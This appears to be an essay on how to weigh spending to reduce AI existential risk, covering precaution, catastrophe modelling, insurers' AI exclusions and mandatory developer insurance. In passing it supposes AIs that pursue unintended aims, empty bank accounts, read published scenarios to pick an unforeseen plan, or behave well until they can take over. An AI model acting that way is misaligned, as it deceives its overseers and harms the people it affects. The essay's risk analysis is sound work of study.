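*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified, even without counting future generations. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) pointed to huge uncertainty about the quantities involved but praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite a lack of data. Much of that uncertainty is about whether the spending would work.

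Estimating whether a precaution would work requires some knowledge of how the harm would happen. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent, and 30 per cent of that comes from scenarios in which an AI needs private information about particular people. Keeping all such information from AIs could lower the risk to 0.7 per cent at best, and would lower it less if an AI could switch to another plan. Judging a precaution that works against many routes to harm, such as being able to shut an AI down reliably, requires less knowledge of any one route. The householder's argument can justify spending on prevention before anyone has a detailed scenario, but it can't show which precautions to fund.

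### Pascal's mugging, precaution and delay

Critics say the householder's argument would also justify absurd decisions. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007, a stranger demands $10 and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives. Suppose the victim gives this a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the stranger promises to save 10³⁰ lives, the expected benefit is 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people alive today. If the victim assigns a lower probability, the stranger can always promise to save more lives, so anyone who decides by expected benefit alone will hand over the money.

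The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are nowhere near that small. Even the sceptical group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12 per cent chance, which is higher than the woman's chance of a fire this year. A government programme that cut this risk by a tenth would save, on average, about 960,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. People can find that worthwhile without counting future generations or imagining vast numbers.

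This answers the objection only for people who defend a probability of roughly that size. The objection is still strong against someone who says the stakes are so high that any probability is enough. That person never has to defend the knowledge assumption, because a large enough loss makes up for any P(K), however small.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different criticism, aimed at the strong precautionary principle, under which governments should act against any possible serious harm, even when the evidence is speculative. He argued that the principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. The principle forbids both choices, and it seems helpful only because people notice one danger and overlook the other. Similarly, a country that restricts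 AI might leave the lead to less careful developers.

The householder can accept all this because she is comparing costs rather than following a rule against risk. If a restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in one way and raises it by 0.04 in another, she can value it as a reduction of 0.06. Sunstein supported a narrower principle of taking special care against catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, provided that people also consider what the precautions cost. His criticism therefore applies to advocates who describe in detail how AI could kill people but don't explain what could go wrong with their own proposal.

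Delay is one such cost. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, and that a precaution postpones it by a year. The delay costs 30 million lives. To save as many of the people now alive, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by:

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

If AI would prevent only 5 per cent of deaths, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. A fire policy involves no comparable loss, because the woman can live in her house while she pays the premiums.

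One reply is that delay postpones the benefits, while extinction ends them permanently. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future people count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. But this reply depends on a disputed view about people who don't yet exist, and on numbers nearly as large as the mugger's. A more modest reply is that many precautions, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, cause almost no delay. The objection is serious for a long pause in development, and defenders of such a pause have to show that people would use the time to make AI safer.

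### What an underwriter has to know

An underwriter has to specify which events a policy covers, over what period, and how much the insurer will pay, so "something terrible involving AI" is too vague to insure. A firm might have one policy for fraud by outsiders and another for faulty software. If an AI gets a false invoice paid, who covers the loss depends on the steps that led to the payment.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges generative AI by nine criteria that insurers have used for over four decades. It says AI fails three of them outright. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large the largest could be. They also can't see which models their customers run or how carefully, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. If they charge everyone the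 same, careless customers have the most reason to buy, and customers already covered have less reason to take care.

Insurers have nevertheless covered events that had never happened. Lloyd's of London is a market whose members share large risks. For decades it has had them estimate how much they would lose in specified disasters, such as a major earthquake in Los Angeles. Members can use these estimates to judge whether they would survive a disaster, which they need to know even if nobody can say how likely it is.

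Catastrophe models also estimate probabilities. Insurers adopted them widely after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and bankrupted several companies that had relied on their past claims. The modeller simulates thousands of years of storms, calculates the wind at each insured building, and uses engineering data to estimate the damage. If losses exceed $1 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the chance of losses that large is about 1 per cent a year. This works even for a storm larger than any on record because scientists know a lot about weather and how wind damages buildings. A modeller could estimate the damage from the failure of a widely used AI in much the same way, but has no similar science for estimating how often an AI will pursue aims its developers didn't intend.

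Nuclear power is the closest precedent. When the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, no commercial reactor had melted down. Insurers formed pools and offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, a huge amount at the time. The government promised another $500 million, and the act limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. The insurers would pay for less than 1 per cent of that, so they could set a price without knowing how likely the worst accident was, as long as they knew they could afford to lose $60 million.

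### The Treasury's imaginary bombs

The US government runs a yearly exercise to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have not happened. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped offering much terrorism cover, and in 2002 Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury now sends insurers an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing provider with malware. Total losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were estimated at more than $240 billion. Most insurers have to take part, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

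In another of these scenarios, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, but not how the terrorists got the caesium. This omission was fair because the Treasury was asking what the attack would cost, and the damage is the same whoever supplied the caesium. It would be a serious omission in an estimate of the attack's probability, since getting the caesium may be the hardest part.

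An insurer could assume that an AI understood a bank's staff and estimate the cost of the AI emptying the bank's accounts. To price a policy covering that loss, the insurer would also need to know how likely the AI was to gain that understanding and empty the accounts.

### "Dark Speculation"

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the Treasury's exercise to AI and adding probabilities. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An insurer that relies on past claims sees only the first group. Dark speculation aims to move events out of the last group by imagining them before they happen.

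Each round begins when writers at an agency, which could be a government office, a non-profit or an insurer, produce a detailed story of a catastrophe. They send it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have occurred, publishes the story and the new total, and commissions another story.

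To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a Lévy process, a mathematical description of a quantity that changes randomly over time. Their version has a steady trend, small continuous fluctuations and sudden jumps:

X(t) = αt + σW(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

αt is the trend and σW(t) the fluctuations. N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The underwriters ignore the trend and the fluctuations and estimate only the jumps. If catastrophes of one kind occur λ times a year on average and cost ξ each, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, and the agency can add up these losses for different kinds of catastrophe. The figures in this table are invented.

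| Event | Times per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud by an AI agent (observed) | 10 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Long failure of a cloud provider (imagined) | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Collapse of a national power grid (imagined) | 1 in 500 | $400 billion | $800 million |

The total is $1.8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and happens to notice a share π of the imagined risk. If π is 0.2, that analyst counts the $500 million of fraud and a fifth of the remaining $1.3 billion, or $760 million in all, which is less than half of the total.

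The frauds and the cloud failures have the same expected loss but are very different to insure. If every loss is exactly the average size, the yearly total has a standard deviation (ξ√λ) of about $160 million for frauds and $5 billion for cloud failures. An insurer therefore needs far more money in reserve for cloud failures and has to charge for holding it.

The advantage of speculation in this model depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero, as Carpenter and colleagues assume in the main comparison. If underwriters consistently put the grid collapse at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500, the exercise would overstate the risk by $7.2 billion, and the analyst who ignored that risk would be closer to the truth.

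Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters lets the writers imagine the worst without having to defend its probability, and lets the underwriters assign a very low probability to a dramatic story. In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues predict that this discipline would calm exaggerated fears of AI. It might, but underwriters can still commit the conjunction fallacy, as the professional forecasters in Istanbul did, unless they estimate the probability of the general kind of event before they read the story. They have to define that kind of event anyway, because the probability of a bomb on one particular street corner at eleven o'clock on one particular Tuesday is practically zero.

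### Why the stories need causes

Carpenter and colleagues define a narrative as a set of events connected by the actions of people, machines or nature, with no relevant event missing. Each narrative should include at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the catastrophe.

In their example, a terrorist uses an AI to help make a chemical weapon, gets into a laboratory and attacks the New York subway. The story gives a government several places to intervene. It could monitor AI systems for requests like the terrorist's, and a suspicious request could prompt the security services to watch laboratories. If the story were only "terrorists use AI to attack the subway", the underwriters would have less to judge and the government would see fewer ways to intervene.

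An omitted step can therefore hide a difficulty that would lower the probability of harm, an opportunity to prevent it, or both. In the invoice example, if the story says that the AI's knowledge came from the clerk's emails, the underwriter has something to check and the firm has something to change. But a story doesn't need to include every cause. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, longer stories take more work to write, and the extra detail only makes the estimate of the loss more precise. A writer should stop when another detail would no longer change the probability, the loss or the choice of precaution.

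They acknowledge several weaknesses in the model. It treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may lead to others, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and banks. An AI with harmful aims might read the published stories and choose a plan that nobody had written down, so they suggest keeping some stories secret. Nobody can check the estimates against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

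The model also assumes a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Such a person would value the woman's protection against fire at $300, not $554, so the model leaves out the caution central to the householder's argument. It also handles extinction poorly. If someone assigns a practically infinite loss to one story, that loss outweighs everything else in the total, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against basing regulation on such a result.

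### How insurers have treated AI

In practice, insurers have mostly worried about lawsuits. Many business policies don't mention AI at all, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. A Verisk subsidiary that writes standard wording for the industry also produced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work.

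According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted the approved exclusions until customers renewed their policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from the head of the insurance broker Marsh that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". But some British insurers have begun to state that they do cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

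Some insurers also sell new cover. CFC added AI explicitly to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself. But CSIS puts the upper limit of such policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in all. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

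Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally thinks that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She has a stake in the matter because her company sells evidence for pricing AI risks, but the filings also suggest this.

### Making developers buy cover

Gabriel Weil, the law professor from the podcast, wants governments to require AI developers to carry insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to proposals in which AI companies choose and pay the auditors who certify them, because a lenient auditor would get more business. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. Under his plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could afford it. The insurers would judge the risk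 from what they can observe, such as a model's test results, the computing used to train it and how widely the company releases it. They would charge more when they couldn't judge the risk, which would give developers a reason to share information.

The plan requires the law to hold developers responsible for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure.

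Weil accepts that the premium would not reflect the worst risks. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer with $10 billion would run out of money after paying less than a thousandth of such a loss, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a $16 trillion disaster from a $10 billion one. For larger losses, he suggests that all the leading developers share the cost, as American reactor operators do after an accident at any one reactor, and that the government pay the rest. He would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses.

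Weil's other answer is that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is plausible for the break-ins of July 2026, which he cites. It is less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it can take over, because such an AI would generate no small claims for an insurer to learn from.

Other proposals raise the money differently. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests an insurer that the AI companies own jointly, so that each would have a reason to check the others' safety. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a fund, receive a regular fee from the developer, and lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurs. The developer and the investors have to agree on that definition in advance, so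 the bond needs the same kind of precise scenario as an insurance policy.

### Is a refusal to insure evidence of danger?

A reader of Carpenter and colleagues' 2026 essay commented that insurance companies "have already done the math" and refused to cover the risk. Their refusal is weak evidence that they have done the math, because an insurer may refuse when the average loss is large, when nobody knows what it is, or when the losses could all come at once.

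The last of these can make even a modest risk uninsurable. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $300,000 in a year because of a faulty AI. If the faults are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $30 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $30 billion in one year out of 1,000. The expected loss is the same, but a $30 billion loss would probably bankrupt the insurer. According to CSIS, no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of this concentration on a few models.

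The exclusions also concern a different kind of harm. Insurers could see lawsuits over copyright, libel and chatbots, so they had good reason to write the exclusions whether or not AI could ever take over. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent. If insurers were 90 per cent likely to seek exclusions in a world headed for catastrophe and 80 per cent likely otherwise, learning that they sought them should raise the reader's estimate only to about 5.6 per cent.

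Cheap insurance would not be evidence that AI is safe. An insurer doesn't have to set money aside for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Investors in a catastrophe bond have no reason to charge for that risk either, since they would not be alive to bear the loss.

Insurers' behaviour can be a poor guide to a rare risk, as terrorism shows. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism without charging extra. Afterwards many refused to cover it, though there was no attack on a similar scale in the United States in the years that followed.
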